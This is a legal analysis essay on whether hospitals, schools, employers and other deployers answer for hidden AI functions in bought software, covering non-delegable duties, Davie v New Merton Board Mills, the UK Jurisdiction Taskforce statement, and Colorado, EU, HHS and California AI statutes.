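Four reasons recur in these judgments. Injured people need a defendant who can pay. The hirer controls the choice of contractor and can bargain for an indemnity. Some defendants have taken on responsibility for a person's safety and should not be able to escape it by outsourcing the work. Some claimants are too vulnerable, or too dependent on the defendant, to protect themselves. The American judges put more weight on the defendant's ability to pay and on public policy, while the English judges stress responsibility and vulnerability.

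The legal scholar Glanville Williams attacked the idea of non-delegable duties in 1956. He complained that judges called duties non-delegable without explaining why, and so made blameless people pay for others' negligence. He thought liability should rest with whoever was at fault. He argued that contractors were often far richer than the people who hired them, and that the occasional insolvent contractor did not justify such complicated rules.

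Judges have answered both points. Justice Mason of the High Court of Australia replied in 1982 that the law had long imposed special duties on people in certain positions, such as occupiers of premises, and that a school is in a comparable position because children are immature and inexperienced. Lord Sumption thought the circumstances in the older cases had made the reason for the duty reasonably clear. His five features answer the complaint about principle fairly well, since a lawyer can use them to predict most results. The complaint is stronger in New York, where the highest court concedes that it has no clear criteria. The dissenting judge in *Deitrich* observed that under the state's precedents, washing a rubber mat on a pavement may be inherently dangerous, while driving a dump truck full of gravel on hilly, unpaved roads may not be.

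On money, Lady Hale replied that large organisations now outsource work to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. That is plausible for swimming teachers but less so for AI, because a school that buys a tutoring program may be far poorer than the company whose model runs it. That is closer to the situation Williams described. A different argument for the duty is stronger when the supply chain is long. In a passage that the Judicial Council of California reproduces, a state appeal court considered a manufacturer that leaves final assembly to its dealers. Making the manufacturer answer for the dealers spares the injured person from having to discover which firm in the chain was careless. A patient harmed by software from four companies would have the same difficulty, but would still have to show that someone the hospital answers for had been negligent.

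### Which deployers are likely to owe the duty

Hospitals, clinics and dental practices are the strongest candidates for a non-delegable duty, at least when treating their own patients. A hospital that hires a firm to read its patients' scans has delegated part of their care. In the United States, a patient harmed by a careless contractor doctor may not need to rely on a non-delegable duty, because courts often treat such doctors as if they were the hospital's agents, as *How the Apparent Agency Tort Doctrine Came Apart* describes. It is less clear whether a company that only sold the hospital a program has taken over any of the patient's care.

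Schools owe the duty for teaching and supervision, so a school could be liable if a contractor running lessons with an AI tutor negligently injures a pupil. The duty does not extend to everything on the premises. Lady Hale excluded a negligent ice-cream vendor, and the same may apply to a snack machine with a camera in it. University students are usually adults, which makes the first two features harder to establish.

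An employer must provide its workers with a safe workplace, safe equipment and a safe system of working, and English courts have long treated that duty as non-delegable. The duty would probably cover a contractor's careless operation of software that controls machinery or sets the pace of dangerous work. Job applicants are not yet employees, so an applicant rejected by a hidden scoring function would normally have to rely on discrimination or privacy statutes.

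Whether a landlord has a non-delegable duty depends on the country and the harm. In California, anyone in possession of land has a non-delegable duty to keep it reasonably safe, which could cover an electronic gate that a contractor set up badly. That duty concerns physical safety, so it would not help an applicant whom screening software wrongly rejected. In England, a tenant living independently is not in the landlord's custody or care, so Lord Sumption's features do not fit, although other rules apply to hazards on land.

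Apart from the Californian duty to keep premises safe, shops are unlikely to owe a non-delegable duty, because customers come and go as they please and a shop does not usually take charge of them. For example, no one had taken charge of the visitors whom Cadillac Fairview's mall directories scanned.

A software firm that deploys a chatbot or a recommendation tool is the least likely of the six to owe a non-delegable duty. Its users may depend on the product, but dependence alone does not amount to custody or care. That could change if the firm took on responsibility for a vulnerable person, for example by providing treatment through an app. It could also change if a court extended the reasoning in *Kleeman* to other professional services that clients reasonably expect a firm to perform itself.

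## Whether a non-delegable duty covers hidden faults in bought software

Hospitals are among the deployers most likely to owe a non-delegable duty, but that duty does not make them liable for every fault in what they buy. The main obstacle to a claim is an English case in which a careful employer was not liable for a manufacturer's carelessness in making a metal tool. A hospital that buys software with a latent defect, meaning a fault that reasonable inspection would not reveal, can argue that it is in the same position as that employer.

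The argument for holding the deployer liable has five premises:

1. The deployer owes the injured person a non-delegable duty.
2. The hidden function is part of what the deployer undertook to do for that person.
3. The firm at fault is a delegate, meaning that the deployer entrusted it with part of that duty, and not merely a seller.
4. That firm was negligent.
5. Its negligence caused the harm.

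If all five hold, the deployer has broken its own duty, even if it took all reasonable care and did not know the function existed. Otherwise, the injured person needs a different kind of claim.

In England, courts decide whether a non-delegable duty exists by looking for the five features Lord Sumption set out in *Woodland*. The law is slightly less certain for hospitals, because *Woodland* was about a school. Mondaq's *Medical Law Briefing December 2021* (2021) points out that the Supreme Court's remarks about hospitals were obiter, meaning that the decision did not depend on them and later courts need not follow them. But appeal judges have been making similar remarks since 1942, and the Court of Appeal has since held that the owner of a dental practice owed such a duty. A court is therefore unlikely to decide that a hospital owes no duty just because the remarks in *Woodland* were obiter.

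What the deployer undertook depends on its relationship with the claimant. A hospital undertakes to diagnose and treat its patients, but not to answer for everything that happens to them in the building. The third premise is the most difficult, because a firm that sells software does not obviously take over any of the buyer's duties.

### The fitter's drift

In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills Ltd* (1959), a maintenance fitter was knocking out a metal key with a hammer and a drift, a bar for shaping or enlarging holes in metal, when a particle flew off the drift and into his eye. The drift looked sound, but careless heat treatment had left it too hard. Commercial Motor's *Employers' Liability for Faulty Equipment Decided* (1959) reports that his employer had bought it seven years earlier from a reputable supplier, which had bought it from a reputable manufacturer. Only tests that nobody could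 reasonably expect of an employer would have revealed the fault.

The Court of Appeal had already found for the fitter against the manufacturer. He then asked the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, to hold his employer liable as well. He argued that an employer should be liable if anyone in the supply chain had been negligent, whether or not the employer had dealt with them. He did not claim that his employer had been careless.

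The Lords unanimously rejected this. Viscount Simonds observed that the chain might begin with somebody digging up the raw material on another continent, and that every employer would then hand out tools at its own risk. He accepted that an employer cannot escape its duty by hiring an expert to perform it, but he thought it a misuse of language to say that an employer who buys goods in the market has delegated a duty to the manufacturer. The Lords also said that a Scottish court was wrong in 1953 to hold an employer liable by treating employer and manufacturer as one.

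The employer in *Davie* had no contract with the drift's manufacturer, but the Lords indicated that they would have reached the same result if it had bought the drift directly, according to Anderson's *Employer's Liability for Defective Equipment*, a note in the *Sydney Law Review*. A hospital can therefore rely on *Davie* even against a claim about its own tier-one vendor. Viscount Simonds also refused to take into account that employers usually carry insurance and employees do not. Nine years later in California, Chief Justice Traynor counted insurance among his reasons for making Mrs Rath pay for her garage's mistake.

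*Davie* protects an employer only if it bought from a reputable firm and made any inspection that was reasonable. Viscount Simonds approved an earlier judge's remark that people who buy tools from well-known makers may assume they are fit for use and need not inspect them every day, week or month. The Texas courts had taken a similar view of a lantern that broke while a railway employee was cleaning it. According to the Texas Commission of Appeals (1920), the railway had bought a standard lantern from a reputable manufacturer and had no duty to examine it minutely for latent defects. The court had called the lantern a simple appliance, and few people would describe a hospital's computer system that way.

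Software also differs from a drift because it can change after the sale. The drift's steel was as hard on the day of the accident as when the employer bought it, whereas a records system may gain a new function in an overnight update. Employers in 1959 did not have to consider how often to re-inspect a tool that its manufacturer kept altering. A court may not consider a hospital a careful buyer if the hospital never reads its vendor's release notes.

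### What Parliament changed in 1969

Ten years after *Davie*, Parliament reversed the result for employees. The *Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969* covers personal injury to an employee at work caused by a defect in equipment the employer provided for its business. If the defect is wholly or partly a third party's fault, the law also treats the injury as the result of the employer's negligence. The employee does not have to identify the third party, such as which of several suppliers was careless. The employer cannot contract out of this liability, though it can seek to recover its money from whoever was at fault.

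Suppose a motorised hospital bed has a latent fault in its control software because the maker tested it carelessly. The bed drops, injuring a nurse and the patient lying in it. The nurse can rely on the Act without having to show that the hospital delegated anything to the maker. The patient cannot rely on the Act, and *Davie* is an obstacle to the patient's claim against the hospital, even though the same fault injured both people and was equally hard for the hospital to discover.

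Software built into a bed is probably part of the equipment, but software running on an ordinary office computer is a harder case. *Liability for Defective Ship* describes a claim by the estate of Leo Coltman, third engineer of the *Derbyshire*, which sank off Japan in 1980 with the loss of everyone on board. The estate sued the shipowners, alleging that the shipbuilder was at fault and that the 90,000-ton ship was "equipment" under the Act. The House of Lords eventually agreed that a ship could be equipment. In *Chuhan v Dechert LLP* (2025), the claim concerned a door handle whose securing bolt was allegedly 8 millimetres too short. A court that treats a ship as equipment may also be willing to include a computer program, but a program is not a physical object and the Act dates from 1969.

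The Act has become more important to injured workers. For accidents since 1 October 2013, a breach of the main health and safety regulations no longer gives them a civil claim by itself, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains. But the Act covers only personal injury, so it does not help an employee if a hidden function miscalculates their pay.

Lawyers could cite the Act on either side of a patient's claim. The patient's lawyer could argue that Parliament recognised the result in *Davie* as unjust, so courts should not extend it to software. The hospital's lawyer could reply that Parliament could have changed the rule for everyone but changed it only for employees. The hospital's argument is stronger, because the patient's lawyer is asking a judge to do for patients what Parliament chose to do only for employees.

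### A seller that also does the repairs

*Clark v. Dziabas*, the Californian case about the soldered brake line, protects buyers in a similar way. Dziabas was not liable for the mistakes of people who had worked on the car before he owned it, provided that a reasonable inspection afterwards would have missed those mistakes.

The dealer's role is useful for thinking about software because, according to the California Supreme Court, the agency that sold Dziabas the used car also overhauled its brakes about six months later. On the court's reasoning, Dziabas would not have been liable if the agency had carelessly soldered the brake line before the sale, unless someone should have spotted the fault afterwards, but he would have been liable if it had done the same poor work during the overhaul.

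Software vendors often both sell a product and maintain it. A fault already in the program when it was sold resembles bad soldering on a used car. A fault introduced by an update, or an old one that the vendor should have found during maintenance, resembles a bad overhaul. When a deployer rents software that runs on the vendor's computers, it is hard to say when the sale ended and the maintenance began. A claimant would do better to focus on what the vendor did after the contract started than on how it built the product.

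The comparison is limited because California's presumption of negligence put the burden of proof on Dziabas, whereas an English patient suing a hospital would normally have to prove that somebody was negligent.

### The Taskforce's hospital example

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. The Taskforce is an initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, considers a hypothetical NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which buys an AI diagnostic tool from a firm and uses it on patients. It concludes that the trust could not escape liability by arguing that a defect in the tool was the developer's fault. *You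 could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare that the trust has taken responsibility for providing.

A&O Shearman reads the example as meaning that the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that a party owing a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

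Courts do not have to follow the statement, whereas *Davie* is a decision of the country's highest court. The statement's discussion of non-delegable duties was also a late addition. The Taskforce consulted on a draft from 14 January to 13 February 2026, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that the draft dealt only with vicarious liability. Respondents therefore had no chance to comment on the wording of the hospital example.

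The statement's scope is also slightly unclear for NHS trusts. Burges Salmon list issues arising from public authorities' use of AI among the topics it excludes, and an NHS trust is a public authority. But the exclusion presumably concerns challenges to official decisions, because a patient's claim for compensation belongs to private law.

The example does not make the trust liable for every error the tool makes. The trust's imagined excuse is that the developer was at fault, so the example assumes fault. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin link the example to the *Woodland* test, under which the outside party must have been negligent in performing the function it took over. The Taskforce also wrote that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", a passage that Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes in discussing product liability.

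Neither Mandagere nor Bishop and Richards-Gaskin mention *Davie* when they explain the hospital example. Mandagere's reason is that diagnosis is an integral part of a hospital's duty. That may well be true, but it does not distinguish the example from *Davie*, where the Lords were willing to assume that providing proper tools was part of the employer's duty and still found for the employer. They held that buying a tool does not delegate that duty to the tool's maker. The hospital example is consistent with *Davie* only if there is some reason to treat the developer of a diagnostic tool as more than a seller.

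### Telling a delegate from a seller

The Lords in *Davie* did not agree on how to define a delegate. Viscount Simonds thought an employer was liable only for people to whom it had delegated its duty, and that these could sometimes include agents and independent contractors. Lord Keith said only that buying from a wholesaler or retailer was not, by itself, delegation.

Lord Reid came closest to a test. He thought an employer was liable for a contractor engaged to carry out the employer's own duty if the employer's staff might normally have done the work, "at least if the negligent workmanship is discoverable by reasonable inspection". Hospital staff normally read scans, so a firm whose software reads them instead fits most of his description. But his qualification leaves open whether the hospital is liable when nobody there could have found the fault, which is usually the case with hidden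 faults.

Anderson thought that no sensible policy could explain the Lords' distinction. An employer who buys a drift from the maker's stock is not liable for the maker's negligence. If the maker has run out and agrees to make one specially for the order, the employer may well be liable, although the worker faces the same danger from the same kind of tool. Software makes this problem worse, because vendors commonly adjust a standard product for each customer. A vendor that sets the alarm threshold on a monitoring program to suit one hospital might be that hospital's delegate, but only a seller to another hospital that kept the default setting.

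A more useful distinction is between supplying something that staff use to do a job and doing the job for them. The fitter did the work and used the drift as a tool. A radiologist who examines every scan and uses software to highlight suspicious areas is also using a tool, though a far more complicated one. If the software reads the scan and nobody checks the result, the hospital has handed over the diagnosis. Conventus Law's *New world order* makes a similar point about mammograms. Where a trust has no internal double-check, a patient could argue that the trust owed a non-delegable duty and kept primary responsibility for the standard of the reading.

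A hospital could object that software does not care for anyone. Lord Sumption required the outside party to exercise the defendant's care of the claimant, and the engineers may have finished the program years before the patient fell ill. This objection is fairly strong when a hospital buys a program outright and runs it on its own computers, but weaker when the developer receives each patient's scan, processes it and sends back a result. If the hospital had sent the scans to an outside company of radiologists, the patient could have sued the hospital for the radiologists' carelessness. Lady Hale thought that a schoolgirl's right to compensation should not depend on how her school had arranged the swimming lessons, and it is hard to see why a patient's right should depend on whether the outside company used doctors or a model.

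A longer supply chain adds a difficulty, because the careless firm must also be the delegate. Suppose that a hospital's vendor counts as a delegate and has tested its product properly, but a second-tier component supplier built the model carelessly and left a latent fault in it. The vendor could say that it bought the model from a reputable source, just as the employer bought the drift. The vendor would then be blameless, and the hospital would not have delegated anything to the careless supplier. The patient would have to show that the vendor's own testing was poor, or persuade the court that the hospital's duty covers firms to which its vendor passed part of the work.

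### Proving carelessness and its effect

A wrong answer from a diagnostic tool does not prove that anybody was negligent. A tool that misses three tumours in every hundred may have been built carefully, and may be better than the doctors it assists. Mandagere reports that courts are likely to look at what data the developer fed into the model and how it tested the results, because even developers may not know how a machine-learning system came to work as it does. A negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the error hard to predict.

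Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) considers a clinician who reasonably relies on a tool that turns out to be wrong. The defendant will argue that the claim fails because the clinician was not negligent, which may leave the patient to pursue the developer or supplier. But if the Taskforce is right about non-delegable duties, the trust would be liable for the developer's carelessness even if the clinician acted reasonably. The patient would still have to prove that carelessness with evidence from inside the developer's business, since the hospital may know no more than the patient about how the model was trained.

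A vendor may be careless in failing to disclose an AI function, even if it built the model carefully. For example, it might know that its risk score is unreliable for children and switch it on without telling the hospital that it exists. Even if nobody could have made the score better, the hospital cannot prevent its use on children without knowing about it.

The patient must also show what would have happened without the carelessness. Clyde & Co warn that it may be hard to reconstruct what a properly used AI tool would have produced. An expert could run the software again with different inputs, but only if the old version of the model and the patient's data still exist. Hospitals that are unaware of an AI function have little reason to keep records of it.

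English courts can be lenient with a claimant when the defendant's own breach of duty has caused a gap in the evidence. In Mandagere's account, the Taskforce suggests that this could apply if a developer failed to ensure, as it should have, that its system recorded certain inputs. It would be a new but logical step for a patient to argue that the same leniency should apply in a claim against the hospital, because a non-delegable duty makes the developer's carelessness the hospital's own breach.

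### Three cases in one hospital

Suppose a hospital knowingly buys AI software to find tumours in chest scans. The developer carelessly left one make of scanner out of its tests, and the software misses a tumour in a scan from one of those scanners. The hospital chose a reputable developer and made sensible checks, which did not reveal the fault.

The hospital owes its patient a non-delegable duty, and reading scans is plainly part of what it undertook. The outcome depends on whether the developer was a delegate. If the software cleared the scan without a radiologist looking at it, the patient has a good argument that the hospital delegated the diagnosis, and the Taskforce's example supports that argument. If a radiologist also read the scan, the hospital can compare the software to the fitter's drift. It can also dispute causation, because a competent radiologist might have missed the tumour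 anyway. The patient's case against the developer for carelessness looks strong, since testing a medical product on common makes of scanner is a basic precaution.

Now suppose the hospital buys a system for storing patient records. The vendor has built in a triage model, which scores each referral letter for urgency and sorts the outpatient waiting list by the result. The vendor mentions this only in a manual for software engineers, and the staff think the list is sorted by date. The vendor never tested the model on letters about children, and a sick child waits four months longer than she would have under the old system.

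Deciding which patients to see first is part of a hospital's care, whether or not the hospital knows what is making the decision. Causation is also unusually simple here, because sorting the old list by date would show when the child's turn would have come. But the hospital hired the vendor to store records, not to rank patients. Delegation normally means entrusting somebody with a task, and the hospital could argue that it cannot have entrusted the vendor with a task it did not know about. The child's lawyers could reply that the vendor was doing the hospital's triage and that the hospital relied on the result every day. They could add that a hospital should not improve its legal position by knowing less about its own systems.

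None of the English or Californian cases settles this. Ontario's privacy regulator rejected a similar argument from the University of Waterloo, but it was applying a privacy statute, not the law of negligence. The child may have a simpler claim in ordinary negligence, because a hospital that does not know how its waiting list is sorted may itself be careless. If it is, she can sue without proving that it delegated anything.

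Finally, suppose the same hospital rents check-in kiosks for its waiting room. Without telling the hospital, the company that runs them uses their cameras to estimate each patient's age and mood, and sells these estimates to an advertiser. A patient finds out and is upset.

The hospital still owes the patient a non-delegable duty, but estimating moods for an advertiser is not part of the healthcare it undertook to provide. The patient could point out that check-in is part of a hospital visit and that the hospital delegated it to the kiosk company. But the hospital breached its duty only if the company performed that task negligently, and the kiosks checked everyone in correctly. The answer might change if the camera software crashed a kiosk and a man with chest pains never appeared on the doctors' list, because the company would then have done check-in badly.

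In the original version, the patient's complaint is about privacy. A regulator could hold the hospital responsible under a privacy statute without deciding whether the kiosk company was a delegate or a seller.

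## Deployers' duties under discrimination, privacy, health and AI statutes

Many statutes bind a deployer directly, without proof that its vendor was a delegate. They differ in how they treat a deployer that did not know about an AI function. Some prohibit a result, such as screening out one racial group in hiring without good reason, and ignorance is no defence. Others require the deployer to make reasonable efforts to find out. A newer group, including the EU's AI Act and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires deployers to supervise certain systems or tell people about them, which they can hardly do for a system they don't know about.

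### Liability for the result

The leading American case on unintended discrimination, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), concerned selection tools that an employer had obtained from outside. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two standard aptitude tests for jobs in every department except the lowest-paid. These requirements excluded black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones, and nobody had shown that they measured the ability to do the jobs. The US Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

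Congress wrote this rule, known as disparate impact, into the statute in 1991. The applicant must show that a particular employment practice caused the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

Suppose an employer's recruitment software contains a hidden function that ranks applicants and pushes women down the list. The employer's ignorance is no defence, and it makes it harder to defend the score as job-related, because the employer doesn't know what the score measures. Applicants must normally identify the practice that harmed them, but they are even less likely than the employer to know about the ranking. Federal law does treat the whole selection process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated. Even if the applicants win, they can get remedies such as back pay, but compensatory damages are available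 only for intentional discrimination.

In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies, by executive order, to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The order could not repeal Title VII, and workers can still bring their own claims.

Several states have moved the other way. California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, apply the state's ordinary discrimination law to these tools and make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim. New Jersey's civil rights regulator announced in January 2025 that an employer can be liable for a discriminatory tool even if another company developed it, and the state adopted rules on disparate impact that December. (Whether the vendor is liable as well is the question in *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant's suit against a recruitment software company.)

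Colorado's new Act provides that using automated technology is no defence to a discrimination claim. It also directs courts to divide responsibility between deployers and developers according to their relative fault. An employer could therefore ask for a small share of the blame if its vendor had concealed a ranking function, but not if the employer had ignored the vendor's warnings. The Act voids any contract clause that indemnifies either firm for its own part in unlawful discrimination, so the two cannot settle their shares in advance. It makes an exception for a developer that met its disclosure duties and whose customer used the product in a way the developer never intended.

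Privacy statutes can work in the same way: not knowing about the cameras in its vending machines did not excuse the University of Waterloo.

### Duties to make reasonable enquiries

A lawyer who files a paper in a US federal court must sign it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature certifies that the paper has a proper basis in fact and law, as far as the lawyer can tell "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court called this a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". It held that a judge could penalise only the lawyer who signed a baseless paper, not the law firm. Since a 1993 amendment, firms normally share the penalty.

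This duty is non-delegable in a stricter sense than a hospital's, because a signing lawyer must exercise their own judgement and may not rely on a trusted colleague's checking at all. But a lawyer who made a reasonable enquiry has complied with Rule 11 even if the paper turns out to be wrong, whereas a hospital is liable for its contractor's negligence even if the hospital itself took care.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York applied the rule to generative AI. Steven Schwartz had researched a filing with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, so the case does not show how he would have penalized an honest mistake.

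Schwartz knew what he was using. Suppose instead that a lawyer runs a brief through an editing program without knowing that its latest update includes a text generator, and the program adds a citation to a nonexistent case. Pleading that nobody had advertised the program as AI would not help the lawyer much, because the lawyer had to check the brief rather than the program, and looking up the citation would have exposed the error whatever had produced it.

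Few deployers can protect themselves so easily. Anyone who looks up an invented court case can find that it doesn't exist, but a rejected job application looks the same whether or not a hidden score caused the rejection. Such a deployer has to enquire into the product itself.

Under 45 CFR 92.210, American health providers and insurers that receive federal funding must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". They also have "an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, according to CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

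The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) does not prescribe particular steps, but its Office for Civil Rights suggested several in a January 2025 letter, including reading the office's own discussion of tools that assess the risk of conditions such as heart failure and cancer. The National Law Review reports that the office may consider an organisation's size and resources when deciding whether its efforts were reasonable. The office has not explained how often an organisation must reassess a tool for bias (as McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* points out), and this is a large gap for software that changes overnight.

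The hidden triage model in the hospital records system, which made a sick child wait four extra months, might fall under the rule if the hospital were in the United States. The vendor might argue that the model only schedules appointments, and McDermott lists patient scheduling among the uses that the rule does not cover. But deciding how urgently a patient needs to be seen is a clinical judgement, so the hospital would be unwise to rely on that argument. It is less clear whether the model has an input that "measures" age. It has no field for a date of birth, but it reads referral letters, which normally give the patient's age.

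If the rule applies, the result depends on what the hospital asked. A hospital that reviewed only products sold as clinical AI would have missed the model. One that asked every software vendor which features score, rank or filter patients, and what information those features use, would probably have found it, since the vendor had described it in a manual for engineers. If the vendor had answered falsely, the hospital would have a good argument that its efforts were reasonable. The separate ban on discrimination would still apply, because it has no exception for hospitals that made enquiries.

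Hospitals can draw on documents that other rules require. Developers of federally certified health software must describe the intended use, known risks and training data of any predictive tool they supply with it. But HHS has proposed revising these "AI model card" requirements, according to Covington (2026). If it cuts them back, hospitals will have to ask for more of this information themselves.

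Enforcement is also uncertain. Health organisations had to comply with 92.210 by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology warned that year that changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made HHS's intentions less clear. The rule itself remains in place so far. A court has struck out other parts of the 2024 regulations that introduced it, mainly on gender identity, but the list of those parts published in June by the Federal Register (2026) does not include 92.210.

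### Duties that take knowledge for granted

Colorado's Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 statute that the state never implemented, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*. The old statute would have imposed duties of care and risk assessments on those using "high-risk" AI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the new one replaces these requirements with notices and limited rights for consumers.

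The Act covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. An organisation doing business in Colorado that deploys such a system has four main duties:

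- It must give people clear notice before using the system, which it can do with a prominent public notice.
- If the decision goes against someone, it must describe the system's role to them in plain language within 30 days, and explain how they can learn more.
- On request, it must tell that person how to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.
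- It must keep records for three years.

The Act does not limit these duties to deployers that know, or should know, that they have a covered system. A deployer is a business that "deploys" a covered system. *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft from the Colorado Department of Law, defined deploying as using the system in a way that materially influences a decision.

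A hypothetical haulage company in Denver uses recruitment software that starts scoring applicants after an update. The recruiters think the list is in order of arrival and interview the first twenty people on it. From January, the company will break the law whenever it fills a post this way, because it has posted no notice and will send rejected applicants no explanation.

The company could argue, though weakly, that its recruiters did not "use" a ranking they had never heard of. They used the order of the list, which the ranking produced. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the state attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. The rules presume that a score or ranking influenced a decision if it was "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". A recruiter who reads a ranked list has arguably reviewed a ranking.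 The presumption may not cover software that deletes half the applications before anyone sees them, because it is harder to say that a recruiter reviewed its output, but the state could still prove the influence without the presumption. An option the state published for comment in August expressly included output used to screen what the decision-maker sees.

The Act requires the deployer to supply the system's name, version, developer and data sources only to the extent that the developer has provided the necessary information. This limit does not apply to the plain-language account of the system's role. Under the August draft, a deployer that could not explain how a system had influenced a decision would be in breach.

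Developers must give deployers documentation about intended uses, training data and known limitations, and must notify them of material updates, which should make surprises rarer. Release notes on a website are enough only if the developer also tells each deployer directly that it has published them, so the haulage company's vendor could not rely on a line in notes it had not told the company about. The August draft also included a rule for companies that build products on other firms' systems. In its example, a company that builds an application on another firm's large language model must, as far as possible, obtain the documents that the Act requires from developers further up the chain, and must pass them to its customers.

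A developer owes the disclosures only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for decisions of this kind. A component supplier is not a developer if its product ends up in a covered system without the supplier's "actual knowledge". The Act's knowledge test therefore protects firms further up the supply chain, but not the deployer.

Responsibility is also unclear when the AI belongs to a firm that the deployer has hired. If the haulage company took its shortlists from a staffing agency, it might never see the agency's software. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law acknowledged that the Act "does not explicitly contemplate" deployers that do not operate the system themselves. The Department used a staffing agency as its example and asked the public which party should be responsible.

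Hospitals are mostly exempt from the main rules. An organisation covered by the federal health privacy law has to follow them only for employment decisions, though it must also make some separate disclosures for decisions about financial assistance. For other uses, it must give patients a general notice that it uses "advanced technologies", which it can include in its standard paperwork on patients' rights. A hospital could give that notice without knowing about any of the AI systems it uses, and the parents of the child on the waiting list would learn nothing useful from it.

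The EU's AI Act also defines a deployer without mentioning knowledge, as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for non-personal purposes. If the system is "high-risk", as most software for ranking job applicants is, Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep any logs the deployer controls for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace, and deployers must tell people when one helps to make certain decisions about them.

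These duties assume that the provider has identified itself and supplied instructions. Suppliers have separate duties to provide information, but if they don't, a deployer whose product contains a hidden ranking function has no instructions to follow and no reason to appoint an overseer. Article 26 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Amendments to the Act followed in 2026.

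### Whether it pays not to look

A company that suspects its software contains AI may wonder whether it is safer not to ask. If it confirms this, it will have to write notices, train reviewers and answer requests from rejected applicants, an expense it may avoid for years by not asking.

The text of the Colorado Act does not exempt the company, but ignorance helps if the state takes action. Before suing, the attorney general must normally send a notice and allow 60 days to fix the violation, if it can be fixed. The company can lose this chance if it violated the Act "knowingly" or repeatedly. A company that investigated, found the ranking function and did nothing may therefore not get the warning that an unaware company usually would. The EU's Act makes a milder distinction, in that authorities consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set a fine.

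Colorado's enforcement policy increases the advantage of ignorance. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, quotes the attorney general's office as promising to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. Crenshaw complains that the promise does not bind the office later and does not define an egregious violation. The complaint is fair, and for the same reasons a company that hopes to benefit from its own ignorance cannot rely on the promise.

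The risk of being caught probably matters more than any of this. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice requirements, and the Act gives individuals no new right to sue. An applicant who never receives a notice has no reason to suspect that software was involved or to complain. In the Canadian cases, the public found out about the face analysis only because of words on a screen, but a ranking function inside recruitment software displays nothing to applicants.

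The haulage company also has good reasons to look. Without looking, it would notify none of its rejected applicants, and the attorney general could call that a repeated violation even if each failure was innocent. The Chamber has asked the state to confirm that "repeated" means systemic or uncorrected failures, which suggests its members see the danger. The right to a warning expires in 2030. American courts also often treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, although the attorney general would have to persuade a court to apply that idea here.

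A company's strongest reason to check for hidden ranking comes from discrimination law rather than the notice rules. If the ranking discriminates, the company may be liable regardless of what it knew, and it will struggle to justify a score it cannot explain. Not checking saves the cost of notices but leaves the company exposed to this larger liability, so it is attractive only if the company expects never to face a discrimination claim. Some companies may reasonably expect that, because secrecy about the ranking keeps applicants from suing as well as from complaining about missing notices.

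The health rule deals with the problem more directly, because failing to make reasonable efforts is itself a breach, so a hospital that decides not to ask its vendors has already broken the rule. But the rule is vague, and a hospital cannot be sure in advance how much asking is enough. Colorado's 2024 statute would also have required deployers of high-risk systems to assess the risks, but the state dropped that requirement before anyone could see whether it worked.

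### What California's AB 316 changes

California has instead removed a defence. Since 1 January 2026, a state law known as AB 316 has barred any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to civil claims generally.

The usual example of the forbidden argument is a Canadian case. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and later argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal disagreed and awarded him $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites the case but acknowledges that there were no examples of the defence succeeding, so the legislature was closing off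 the argument before a court could accept it.

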